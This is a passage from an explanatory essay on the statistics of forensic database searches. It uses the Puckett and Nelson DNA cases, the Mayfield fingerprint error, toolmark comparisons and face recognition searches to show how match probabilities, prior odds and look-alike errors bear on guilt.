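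In real cases, when police find a suspect by searching a database, they often have no other evidence against him. Balding and Donnelly said that the overall case may then be much weaker, even though the DNA evidence is not.

### Two million men and one match

Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, was killed in her San Francisco apartment in December 1972. The case was unsolved until 2004, when a search of California's offender database linked badly deteriorated DNA from the attacker's sperm to John Puckett, a 70-year-old with a history of rape (Felch and Dolan, *DNA matches aren't always a lock*, 2008). The database held 338,000 profiles, and the laboratory put the random match probability at 1 in 1.1 million (*DNA's Dirty Little Secret*, Washington Monthly, 2010).

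Multiplying the two gives 338,000 ÷ 1,100,000, or 0.31, the "one in three" that Puckett's lawyers wanted the jury to hear. Strictly, this is the expected number of chance matches if the killer was not in the database. The probability of at least one such match is about 26 percent.

Neither 1 in 1.1 million nor 1 in 3 is the probability that Puckett was innocent. To get that, one has to say who else could have done it. Suppose that 2 million men, including everyone in the database, were equally likely to be the source before the search. The search ruled out everyone in the database except Puckett, which leaves 1,662,000 men whom nobody had tested. At 1 in 1.1 million each, about 1.5 of them would be expected to match. So the probability that Puckett was the source is:

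1 / (1 + 1,662,000/1,100,000) = 40 percent

Both of the rival hypotheses lead to this number.

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett is the source | 1 to 1,999,999 | 1.32 million | 0.66 to 1 |
| The source is in the database | 338,000 to 1,662,000 | 3.25 | 0.66 to 1 |

Odds of 0.66 to 1 are a probability of 40 percent. The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 400,000, but the prior odds differ by the same factor in the opposite direction, since the killer was far more likely to be somewhere in the database than to be one particular man in it. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, prove that the answers agree whatever each person's prior probability is. Once everyone else in the database has failed to match, "the source is in the database" and "Puckett is the source" mean the same thing.

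This also answers Stockmarr's objection to hypotheses suggested by the data. Naming Puckett only after seeing the match does call for a penalty, but the prior odds of 1 to 1,999,999 already include it. Multiplying p by n as well would count the search twice. The opposite mistake is to use the full likelihood ratio with prior odds that suit an ordinary suspect. If jurors wrongly supposed that the police had picked out Puckett for good reasons, and gave him a 10 percent chance of being the killer before hearing about the DNA, the match would raise the odds of his guilt to more than 120,000 to 1.

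The same reasoning applies when the police compare one man with many unsolved crimes. Balding and Donnelly showed that the likelihood ratio for the crime he matches is almost exactly what it would have been without the search. But the prior odds are again low, because a thief about whom the police know nothing else is very unlikely to have committed any particular burglary.

### What multiplying by the database size is good for

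The argument so far supports Balding and Donnelly, but np, the database size multiplied by the random match probability, does have a proper use. Slooten and Meester ask how often a single match will be right over many searches, without specifying who matches. The odds that such a match is right are 1/(np) multiplied by the odds that the source is in the database, so enlarging the database can make a single match less reliable.

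Suppose a trace has a random match probability of 1 in a million, and a database of 100,000 serious offenders has a 40 percent chance of including the source. If a search produces a single match, that match will be right 87 percent of the time. The police then add 100,000 minor offenders, which raises the chance of including the source to 50 percent. The search will now find the right person more often, but a single match will be right only 83 percent of the time.

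This is consistent with the claim that excluding more people makes a match stronger. The probability that a serious offender who matches is the source rises from 87 to 89 percent. The average falls because a minor offender who matches has only a 67 percent chance of being the source. A government deciding whom to put in a database should consider the average, but a jury should consider the probability for the particular defendant, given which kind of offender he is.

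Pollanen suggests that the rival approaches suit different search conditions, but both apply to the same search and answer different questions about it.

### What Puckett's jury heard

The figure of 2 million men was only an assumption. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Men equally likely to be the source, database included | Probability that Puckett was the source |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 87% |
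| 1 million | 62% |
| 2 million | 40% |
| 9 million | 11% |

The last row comes from the prosecutor, David Merin. He told the jury that California had 18 million residents in 1972, about half of them men, and that only eight or nine men in the state could therefore have left the DNA. Puckett was one of them. If the jurors had known nothing else about these men, this would have been an argument for acquittal. Merin nevertheless said in closing that all of the DNA evidence pointed to Puckett and no one else.

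(All of these figures treat everyone in the database as a possible killer whom the search excluded. Many of them must have been women, or children in 1972. This hardly affects the result. If the search had excluded nobody, the 40 percent would fall to 35.)

The jury did know other things about Puckett. He had been in the San Francisco area at the time, according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*. In 1977 he had been convicted of raping two women and sexually assaulting a third, and all three testified. He had threatened them with a knife or an ice pick and forced them into the same sexual act as Sylvester's killer had. But he had tricked them into driving to deserted places by posing as a policeman, whereas Sylvester died at home. None of the fingerprints in her apartment were his.

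If this evidence made Puckett ten times as likely to be the killer as each of the untested men, the 40 percent probability would rise to 87 percent. If it made him a hundred times as likely, it would rise to 98.5 percent. Violent sexual offenders are rare enough that a large multiple seems reasonable, though nobody gave the jury a way to estimate one.

Evidence against someone else could have lowered the probability that Puckett was the source. The main suspect in 1972 was Robert Baker, who had escaped from a mental hospital and had attacked a woman four blocks away two weeks earlier. In his van, police found a parking ticket spattered with blood of Sylvester's type. Baker died in 1978. If this evidence had given him an even chance of being the killer before anyone looked at the DNA, with the other half spread equally over the 2 million men, Puckett would be only 23 percent likely to be the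 source after the search.

The judge did not let the jury hear about Baker, the Arizona pairs, or the database search that had led the police to Puckett. He also excluded the figure of one in three, calling it "essentially irrelevant". When the jurors sent a note during deliberations asking how Puckett had become a person of interest, the judge told them not to speculate.

Courts have a legitimate reason to hide a database search from the jury, since disclosing it may reveal the defendant's criminal record. That reason carried little weight in Puckett's case, because three of his victims had already described his record to the jury. The jurors also needed the answer to their question to judge the prior odds. Without it, they could easily assume that other evidence had led detectives to him.

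The jury convicted Puckett of first-degree murder. One juror, Joe Deluca, later said that the figure of one in three would have changed a lot of things. But jurors might have misread it as a one in three chance that Puckett was innocent, which would be the prosecutor's fallacy with a different number. They would then have put the chance of guilt at 69 percent, when it was only 40 percent if 2 million men were equally likely to be guilty before the search.

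There was also reason to doubt the 1 in 1.1 million figure. The laboratory could read only five and a half loci, but California required at least seven for a search, so the analyst added readings so faint that they were inconclusive. One of them had three possible interpretations. The sample also seems to have contained some of Sylvester's own DNA, and experts often disagree about how to separate such mixtures.

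### Searches that found the wrong person

In 1999 British police arrested Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old from Swindon, for a burglary in Bolton, about 200 miles away. His DNA was in the national database because of an earlier family dispute, and it matched the burglar's at six loci. The random match probability was 1 in 37 million. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease, could not drive, and could hardly dress himself. His solicitor pressed for a test at ten loci, and the new loci ruled him out.

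The database then held about 700,000 profiles, so a search for a burglar who was not in it had about a 2 percent chance of matching someone else. At that rate, fifty such searches would produce about one chance match, and the police were running thousands, so a false match somewhere was close to inevitable. The figure of 1 in 37 million was correct as the chance that a random man would match, but it did not measure how often searches would produce a false match.

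The match was also quite poor evidence against Easton himself. If 20 million untested men had each been as likely as Easton to be the burglar, the probability that he was the source of the DNA would have been 65 percent. But his illness and his distance from Bolton made him much less likely than an average man to have burgled a house there. If they made him even a hundred times less likely, the probability falls to 2 percent.

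A similar false match occurred in Chicago in 2004, when police matched skin cells from a burglary at six loci to Diane Myers, who had been in jail at the time. Myers and Easton were lucky that their circumstances made their guilt nearly impossible. A healthy person who lived nearby and had been asleep in bed would have matched just as well, but without such strong evidence of innocence.

### *People v. Nelson* and the current guidance

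Four months after Puckett's conviction, the California Supreme Court considered in *People v. Nelson* (2008) how prosecutors should present a match found by searching. The facts were much less favourable to the defence than in Puckett's case. In 1976 a man raped and drowned Ollie George, a 19-year-old student, after her car broke down at a Sacramento shopping centre. A search of about 184,000 profiles in the early 2000s matched Dennis Nelson, and further tests agreed at 15 loci. The random match probability was at most 1 in 930 sextillion (a sextillion is 1 followed by 21 zeros).

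Multiplying by 184,000 would have changed this to about 1 in 5 quintillion, and 5 quintillion is far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Nelson had also been a possible suspect in 1976, when a witness who had seen George in a car noted the licence plate of a similar one. If DNA testing had existed then, detectives could have tested Nelson and got the same result without a search, so the case resembles Balding and Donnelly's two trials.

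Nelson argued that scientists had not agreed on how to calculate the significance of a match found by searching, so the usual figure should be inadmissible. The court answered that nobody disputed the calculations. The random match probability measures how rare a profile is, np measures how likely a database is to produce a match, and Balding and Donnelly's method gives the probability that the person is the source. The court said scientists disagreed only about which was most useful, and judges could decide for themselves what was relevant. It cited a legal treatise's point that the defendant is on trial, not the database.

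This is Balding and Donnelly's argument, and it is a sound argument against replacing p with np. But the court then went further and said that the rarity of the profile shows how likely it is that someone other than Nelson was the source, which is true only when the rarity is combined with the prior odds. This error was harmless at 1 in 930 sextillion, but at 1 in 1.1 million, as in Puckett's case, it would be the prosecutor's fallacy with serious consequences. In a footnote, the court left room for defendants in weaker cases to present np to the jury alongside p.

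In 2020, the same court took a narrower view of when np is admissible. Corrigan's opinion in *People v. Turner*, a case about a serial killer whom police identified through a DNA match, suggested that np is not "germane" when p is extremely small but may be admissible when p is relatively high. Kaye comments that it is unclear why or how a court should draw this line. One possible reason is that multiplying a tiny p by n makes no practical difference and may only confuse the jury.

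Kaye writes in the 2025 manual that most journal articles now side with Balding and Donnelly. Mathematically, courts need not inflate the random match probability to protect a defendant. Kaye reports less agreement about which numbers a jury should hear. In the leading decisions, courts have admitted p and assumed that np is also relevant.

Giving the jury both numbers is better than hiding one, but jurors cannot work out the chance that the defendant left the trace from either number without some idea of who else might have left it. In Puckett's trial, it would have been more helpful to tell jurors that the search had excluded everyone else in the database, that if 2 million men could have been the killer, about one or two untested men would also match, and that the other evidence had to show why the killer was Puckett and not one of them.

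### When the laboratory makes a mistake

All of these calculations assume that the laboratory read the profiles correctly. Balding and Donnelly also assumed this, but warned that a court could not take it for granted.

Let e be the probability that a laboratory reports a match between two profiles that are actually different. If the suspect is not the source, the laboratory may report a match because he happens to share the profile, which has probability p, or because he does not share it and the laboratory makes an error, which has probability (1 − p) × e. If the laboratory always recognises a true match, the likelihood ratio of a *reported* match is therefore:

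LR = 1 / [p + (1 − p) × e]

When p is 1 in a billion and e is 1 in 10,000, this is almost exactly 10,000. It is still about 10,000 if the laboratory tests more loci and gets p down to 1 in a trillion. Almost all of the risk of a false match comes from error, so testing more loci adds almost nothing unless it also makes an error less likely.

Concluding that the match has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong would be a version of the prosecutor's fallacy. If 2 million men were equally likely to be the source before the test, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves odds of only 1 to 200 that the matched man is the source, so the match is probably wrong.

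This calculation overstates how often real database searches produce false matches. If a laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching a trace to each person in a database of 338,000, a search would produce about 34 false matches on average. The search in Puckett's case produced one name. An error rate for tests on pairs of samples, such as a trace and a suspect's swab that a technician handles on the same day, does not apply to a computer comparing a trace with records made years earlier.

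A more likely error is that somebody contaminates the trace with DNA from another case, and the search then correctly finds the person whose DNA it was. One such accident incriminates one person, however large the database is. Suppose this happens in 1 search in 10,000, and 1 search in 5 finds the true source. Then about 1 match in 2,000 would be wrong for this reason. These rates are invented because good data are scarce, but they show how the risk of error could be small and still be billions of times the random match probability in *Nelson*.

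Police usually take a fresh sample from the person whom a search identifies, as they did with both Puckett and Nelson. This catches a mislabelled database record but not contamination of the trace, because the contaminating DNA really does belong to the person they are testing. Repeating a test does not necessarily correct a misreading either. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the girl's DNA fully from the rapist's and had mistaken the mixture for one man's profile, which happened to match Durham's. Later tests cleared him, and he left prison in 1997. Puckett's lawyers could not have the trace retested because the laboratory had used it up.

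Some lawyers and scientists have argued that jurors should not hear a match probability far smaller than the chance of a laboratory error, because such a small number will make them forget about errors. American courts have mostly disagreed, and have also declined to require a single figure that combines the risks of a coincidental match and a laboratory error. Kaye notes that some experts doubt they could give a meaningful error rate for a particular case, though they could tell the jury how laboratories perform on proficiency tests. In the United Kingdom, experts do not report match probabilities below 1 in a billion, partly because of doubt that the genetic models are exact for such small probabilities. This cap does not solve the problem of laboratory error, because 1 in a billion is still much smaller than any plausible error rate.

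### The source may be innocent

Nelson's lawyers did not deny that the semen was his. They said that he and George had had consensual sex the weekend before she disappeared, and that someone else had killed her. The jury did not believe this, but the random match probability concerned only whose DNA it was, so it had no bearing on whether their account was true.

In November 2012 intruders broke into the home of Raveesh Kumra, a businessman in Monte Sereno, California, and bound and gagged him, and he died. Investigators found DNA on his fingernails, and a database search matched it to Lukis Anderson, a 26-year-old homeless man from San Jose. Prosecutors charged him with murder. Anderson drank heavily, had no memory of the night, and wondered whether he might have done it.

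The DNA was Anderson's, so a test at more loci would have confirmed the match. But his lawyer found medical records showing that he was in hospital, severely drunk, when Kumra died. The paramedics who took him there went to Kumra's house a few hours later and probably carried his DNA with them, perhaps on the clip they put on patients' fingers to measure oxygen. Anderson spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors released him.

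## Why can a second examination confirm a false match?

Testing four more loci cleared Raymond Easton of the Bolton burglary because the search that found him had not used them. But with fingerprints and tool marks, the second test is usually done by an examiner who looks at much the same features the computer compared. If the computer picked out an innocent person because of those features, there is a good chance the examiner will find a match too.

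Fingerprint examiners look mainly for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. To search for the source of a print from a crime scene, an examiner marks its minutiae, and a computer looks for stored prints with a similar arrangement. The examiner then usually compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the print by eye, as Gibb and Riemen (2023) explain in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. If one candidate seems to come from the same finger, a second examiner checks that conclusion.

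If the source is in the database, he will probably be on the list of candidates. Everybody else on the list is innocent. Their prints are close non-matches, or look-alikes. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) defines these as prints from a different source that correspond to the trace more closely than a randomly selected print would. A larger database makes a search more likely to find the true source, but *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014) points out that it also makes the search more likely to find a look-alike.

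### The likelihood ratio of the second test

Let S mean that a candidate is the source, R that the search retrieved him, and C that an examiner then declared a match. The likelihood ratio of the two results together is:

P(R and C | S) / P(R and C | not S) = [P(R | S) / P(R | not S)] × [P(C | S and R) / P(C | not S and R)]

The factor containing C measures how much the examination adds to the search. Its denominator is the chance that the examiner accepts an innocent person *whom the search has retrieved*. An easy mistake is to use P(C | not S) instead, the chance that the examiner accepts an innocent person chosen at random.

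Suppose an examiner wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 random pairs of prints but 1 in 10 look-alike pairs. (Both rates would hold if 1 random pair in 100 were a look-alike and the examiner never erred on the rest.) Suppose also that the police run 1,000 searches and take the best candidate from each, that 200 of these candidates are the true source, and that the examiner always recognises a true source.

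| | Using the error rate for random pairs | Using the error rate for look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| True sources accepted | 200 | 200 |
| Innocent people accepted | 0.8 | 80 |
| Share of accepted candidates who are the source | 99.6% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio of the examination | 1,000 | 10 |

The right-hand column is the correct one, because the search has already removed the easy comparisons.

If the second test were another run of the same program, it would accept everyone the first run retrieved, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would add no evidence. If the second test used completely unrelated features, the error rate for random pairs would apply. An examiner's comparison falls between these two cases, since a person can see parts of a print that the computer did not use.

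Bias is a different problem. An examiner may know that the computer ranked a candidate first or gave him a high score, or that a colleague has already declared a match. Gibb and Riemen describe how one examiner might hand a case to another with the remark that it is an easy identification, and how a junior examiner might hesitate to contradict a senior one. Hiding this information from the second examiner can reduce bias, but it leaves the look-alike just as similar to the trace. (Witnesses face both problems when police build a line-up around the result of a face recognition search.)

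### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the investigation. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest account of what followed.

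Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven minutiae on a print from the bag and searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates. Green decided that the fourth was the source and, as was normal practice, did not compare the rest. That candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager over a car burglary. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, checked the match and agreed with it, as did Michael Wieners, a chief in Green's unit.

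The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing to link him to the bombings. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that the print did not match his. Two days later the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident" of the match, though they had not yet found out why the Spanish disagreed.

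On 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charging him. On 19 May, Kenneth Moses, an independent court-appointed expert, agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

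Daoud's fingerprints show which of the similarities were real. Green had charted 15 minutiae that the print from the bag seemed to share with Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also corresponded to minutiae on Daoud's finger, in roughly the same positions and with the same numbers of ridges between them. Selection explains these ten. Mayfield and Daoud happened to have similar fingers, and the computer found the similarity, as it was designed to do. Bias explains the other five, which had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. Green had seen them in blurred parts of the print because they were on Mayfield's finger.

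The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls this bias circular reasoning. The best evidence for it comes from the seven minutiae that Green marked before he saw any candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his reading of five of them, for example by deciding that a ridge ended where he had first seen it split. Each change made his reading match Mayfield's print more closely. Comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that four of the five original readings had been right.

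The examiners also relied on details as small as pores, and none of those matched Daoud either. Wieners had found one pair of tiny dots very persuasive. The dots appeared in a print the army took by rolling Mayfield's finger, but not in a flat print of the same finger taken the same day.

Because the search had used only seven minutiae, the rest of the print offered a fairly independent test of the match. Mayfield failed that test, since the whole upper left part of the print did not correspond to his finger. FBI examiners needed a valid explanation for every difference before they could declare a match, so they supposed that a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else, had left that part. But the ridges flowed consistently across the gap between the two parts, and the finger had pressed equally hard on both sides. The Spanish examiners found eight points of similarity with Mayfield but took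 the upper left part as a reason to reject the match.

Investigators reasoned about Mayfield's life in much the same way. They found no record of a trip to Spain, and his passport had expired, which should have counted against the match. Instead, an FBI agent told the court in an affidavit that Mayfield had probably travelled on false documents. Officials had drafted that claim before they searched his home, and they could not later name any basis they had for it at the time except the fingerprint.

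### Four experts who agreed

Green, Massey, Wieners and Moses all wrongly concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Their errors were not independent, because all four compared the print with the same misleadingly similar fingerprint. If their errors had been independent, and each examiner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a wrong print, the chance that all four would do so would have been 1 in a trillion.

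Suppose one finger in 100 million resembles a given print as closely as Mayfield's resembled the one from Madrid. An innocent suspect found in some other way would almost certainly not have such a finger. But 47 million people have 470 million fingers, so the FBI's databases should have contained four or five prints that similar. Moses later said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing eight minutiae, but his experience was a poor guide to what a search of that size could find.

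The other three examiners also knew that Green had declared a match. FBI examiners said a checker hardly ever refused to confirm one. Wieners had never settled such a disagreement since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may mean the first examiners were very careful, or that the checks caught few of their mistakes.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the FBI's way of checking had biased Massey, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, made the same mistake. This argument is weak because the court had asked Moses to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew what other experts had concluded. His mistake could have come from bias, the similarity of the prints, or both.

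The agreement was also less complete than it looked. Two more FBI examiners had glanced at the prints in March and noticed differences as well as similarities. Neither finished the comparison, and the affidavit named only the three who had declared a match.

Kenneth Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had served for 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the inspector general's staff that he had come across 25 to 30 such errors. All but one involved candidates from a computer search. This is worrying, but to tell whether searches raise the risk of error, one would also need to know what share of correct identifications came from searches. If nearly all identifications came from searches, nearly all of the mistakes would too, even if searching added no risk.

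### How often do examiners accept a look-alike?

Kellman and colleagues argue that a single error rate for fingerprint examiners is misleading, because some pairs of prints are much harder than others. Tests have produced very different results depending on how the researchers chose the pairs.

Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, report on a compulsory test of examiners from 125 fingerprint agencies in China. The test included two non-matching pairs of similar prints. In each pair, eight minutiae agreed and another did not. False identifications made up 17 of 107 responses (15.9 percent) for one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) for the other, a combined rate of 21.7 percent. Written comments suggest that most of the examiners who erred had not noticed any important difference between the prints, while a smaller number had noticed one and explained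 it away, as the FBI did with the upper left part of the print from Madrid.

At a false-positive rate of 21.7%, an examiner's declaration of a match is weak evidence. Even if examiners always recognised a true source, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.217, or 4.6.

However, the test had only two look-alike pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The instructions also discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", in line with Chinese practice, so some who were unsure may have guessed. Eldridge and colleagues mention two earlier tests that used one of the same pairs, in which 11 of 124 examiners (9 percent) and 3 of 29 (10 percent) made false identifications, compared with 15.9 percent in China. They also mention a 2012 test in which 158 experts examined five look-alikes from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images, with a false positive rate of 2.2 percent.

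The largest recent test is much more reassuring. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 156 examiners 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different people, all from searches of the FBI's current system. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 2,830 responses to the same-finger pairs and 11,394 to the others, or 14,224 in all.

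| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Since the computer had already retrieved the prints, these are the conditional probabilities that the formula requires. The likelihood ratio of an identification is 62.6/0.2, or about 313. (Rounding matters here. If the 0.2 percent was really 0.15 or 0.25, the ratio would be about 417 or 250.)

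The table applies this ratio, and the 4.6 from Koehler and Liu's test, to candidates with different prior probabilities.

| Chance that the candidate is the source before the examination | After an identification, if the ratio is 313 | After an identification, if the ratio is 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 97% | 34% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 82% |

If the chance that a candidate is the source is 1 in 100, then among 10,000 candidates, 100 are the source and 9,900 are not. Examiners would correctly identify about 63 of the 100 and wrongly identify about 20 of the 9,900. About a quarter of the people they identified would therefore be innocent, even though they wrongly identified only about 1 in 500 of the candidates who were not the source. Telling a jury that the chance of a mistake was 1 in 500 would be the prosecutor's fallacy. A chance of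 1 in 100 is low for a good candidate in an ordinary burglary, but it may have been too high for an American whom a search had matched to a fingerprint from Madrid.

The study's false identification rate of 0.2 percent amounts to about 23 errors, most of them made by one participant. Each non-matching pair went to about 75 examiners, so for every pair that one examiner got wrong, roughly 74 others could have made the same mistake, and none did. This is strong evidence in favour of checking. If a second examiner is independent and errs no more often than the first, a second identification raises the probability in the example from 76 percent to about 99.9 percent.

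Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that the FBI's current system had increased false identifications. They had worried that it would, because it finds closer look-alikes than its predecessor. They suggest that the precautions some agencies take with search results may be working.

It is harder to say how well their result applies to a case like Mayfield's. The study included only 151 non-matching pairs, and To and Cuellar note that the crime-scene-style prints came from 23 people. If 1 in 100 look-alikes found by searching were as misleading as Koehler and Liu's, a random sample of 151 would still have a 22 percent chance of containing none. If only 1 in 1,000 were, it would probably contain none.

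Such pairs may be rare, but they matter a great deal once a second examiner checks every match. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 retrieved look-alikes is treacherous and that each examiner has a 20 percent chance of accepting it. Both examiners would then accept a treacherous pair in 40 of every million comparisons. If each examiner also wrongly accepts 0.2 percent of ordinary pairs at random, both would accept the same ordinary pair in about 4 of every million comparisons. Treacherous pairs would cause about a tenth as many mistakes as ordinary pairs at the first examination, but about ten times as many of the mistakes that remained after the second.

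Examiners may also be more cautious in a study than at work. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025), an article about firearms examiners, notes that they answer "inconclusive" far more often in studies than in casework. If the same is true of fingerprint examiners, and even 1 in 50 of their inconclusive answers about prints from different people would have been an identification in a real case, the false identification rate would more than double.

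### Comparisons hidden in a cut wire

Both fingerprint studies count comparing two prints as one comparison. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) argue in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* that what looks like one comparison may be many, even if the police have only one suspect and one tool.

A wire cutter's blade leaves fine scratches on the cut end of a wire. To find out whether a suspect's cutter made them, an examiner uses it to cut a sheet of the same metal and looks along the cut edge for matching scratches. The blade is much longer than the wire is wide, and nobody knows which part of it cut the wire, so the examiner has to compare the wire with one position after another along the edge.

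In the paper's example, the blade is 15 millimetres long and the wire is 2 millimetres thick, so the wire fits along the blade 15/2 = 7.5 times without overlapping. Because the blade has two sides, there are at least 15 comparisons. A computer that slides a scan of the wire along the cut one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, but these are far from independent because neighbouring positions share nearly all their scratches.

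If each of n independent comparisons has a probability e of producing a false match, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, the same formula as for a database of n innocent people. Vanderplas and colleagues took values of e from three studies of bullets and other fired ammunition because they could not find a study of cut wires. The table gives their results, with a column added for the 15 comparisons in the example.

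| False match rate per comparison | 10 comparisons | 15 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | Most comparisons that keep the risk under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.24% (highest of the three studies) | 52.8% | 68% | 99.9% | 100% | 1 |
| 2% (the three studies pooled) | 18.3% | 26% | 86.7% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.7% | 6.8% | 10% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.45% (lowest of the three studies) | 4.5% | 6.5% | 36.6% | 98.9% | 23 |
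| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1% | 9.5% | 1,053 |

At the pooled rate, the wrong wire cutter would have a 26 percent chance of matching in at least one comparison. If the right one always matched, the likelihood ratio would be about 4, compared with 50 for a single comparison at the same rate. Vanderplas and colleagues question whether wire comparisons are reliable enough for a trial.

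The general argument is sound, but the percentages are rough. Bullets may be easier to compare than wires because they have more structure to help an examiner line them up, so the true rate for wires could be higher. But an examiner also has to turn two bullets to find the best alignment, and the published rates are for the whole examination, so they may already include some hidden comparisons. Multiplying them by 15 would then count those comparisons twice. The paper also calls e a false discovery rate, a term statisticians usually reserve for the share of declared matches that are wrong, but the formula needs the false positive rate.

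The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but some examiners err much more often than others. In a test reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners wrongly matched 0.656 percent of bullets from different guns, and a small number of examiners made most of the errors. Suppose one examiner in ten wrongly matches 20 percent of the time and the other nine never do. The average error rate is 2 percent, so the formula gives a 26 percent chance of at least one false match in 15 comparisons. If the same examiner makes all 15, the average chance is under 10 percent, but it is 96 percent for a defendant whose case goes to the error-prone examiner.

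The row for 1 in 10,000 shows what a database of 1,000 records would require if an examiner compared the trace with every record. In practice, a computer selects a few records for the examiner, who makes fewer comparisons but faces closer look-alikes. The calculation should therefore use the number of candidates examined and the error rate for retrieved candidates. If errors were independent, examining 20 fingerprint candidates at the 0.2 percent rate from Hicklin and colleagues would lead to a false identification in about 4 percent of searches that missed the true source.

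Hidden comparisons can make a match sound more precise than it is. In *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, a talk about the same research, Vanderplas (2025) discusses the trial of Genrich for making pipe bombs. A government expert, O'Neil, testified that three of Genrich's tools were the only ones in the world that could have made certain marks on the bombs. He said he had identified "the individual jaw, the location within that jaw on that particular side". Each jaw, side and location was another place where a match could have turned up by chance, even though naming them sounds like extra support for the match. O'Neil could not have known which to name until he had looked.

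The number of places to compare grows quickly when police seize more than one tool. Vanderplas measured about 982 centimetres of wire-cutting blade in her house, not counting the kitchen, craft room or garden shed. A 2-millimetre wire would fit along it 4,910 times. Even if each position had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a wire that none of her tools had cut would have about a 39 percent chance of matching at least one of them.

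## How have face recognition searches led to the arrest of the wrong people?

Trained examiners made the second comparison after a computer picked out Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint, but after a face recognition search that comparison is often made by a detective, or by a witness who saw the offender briefly some months earlier. In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, knew of 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after such searches (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026).

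### From a picture to a list of names

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. Software turns the face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with templates made from a gallery of stored photographs. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the software lists the highest-scoring faces in order. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by one of the 15, says that the list may contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, and that the offender may be far down it.

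A search can return a list of candidates even when the offender is not in the gallery, because some stored faces will always be more similar to the probe image than the rest. Everyone on the list is then innocent. The chance that the top candidate is the offender therefore depends on how often the gallery includes the offender, as well as on how well the algorithm finds people who are in it. Suppose an algorithm always ranks the offender first when the gallery includes him, and the gallery includes him in 60 percent of searches. The top candidate would be the wrong person in the other 40 percent.

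Some systems express the similarity score as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a probability. A score of 93 percent measures how close two templates are on the software's scale. The probability that they come from the same person also depends on how many innocent people would score as highly and whether the offender is in the gallery.

FACES, a system that the sheriff of Pinellas County runs for police across Florida, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. Suppose each image shows a different innocent person, there is an even chance that the offender is in the gallery too, and, if he is, his photograph would score at least 93 percent four times out of five. The probability that a search gives the offender such a score is then 0.4. The table uses invented false positive rates to show how the meaning of the score varies with the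 rate.

| Chance that an innocent person scores at least 93 percent | Innocent people expected to do so | Share of such high scorers who are the offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.04 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 51% |
| 1 in a million | 38.5 | 1% |

A blurred, shadowed or turned face gives the software less information for telling people apart. This tends to move a search toward the lower rows of the table and makes the real offender less likely to score highly.

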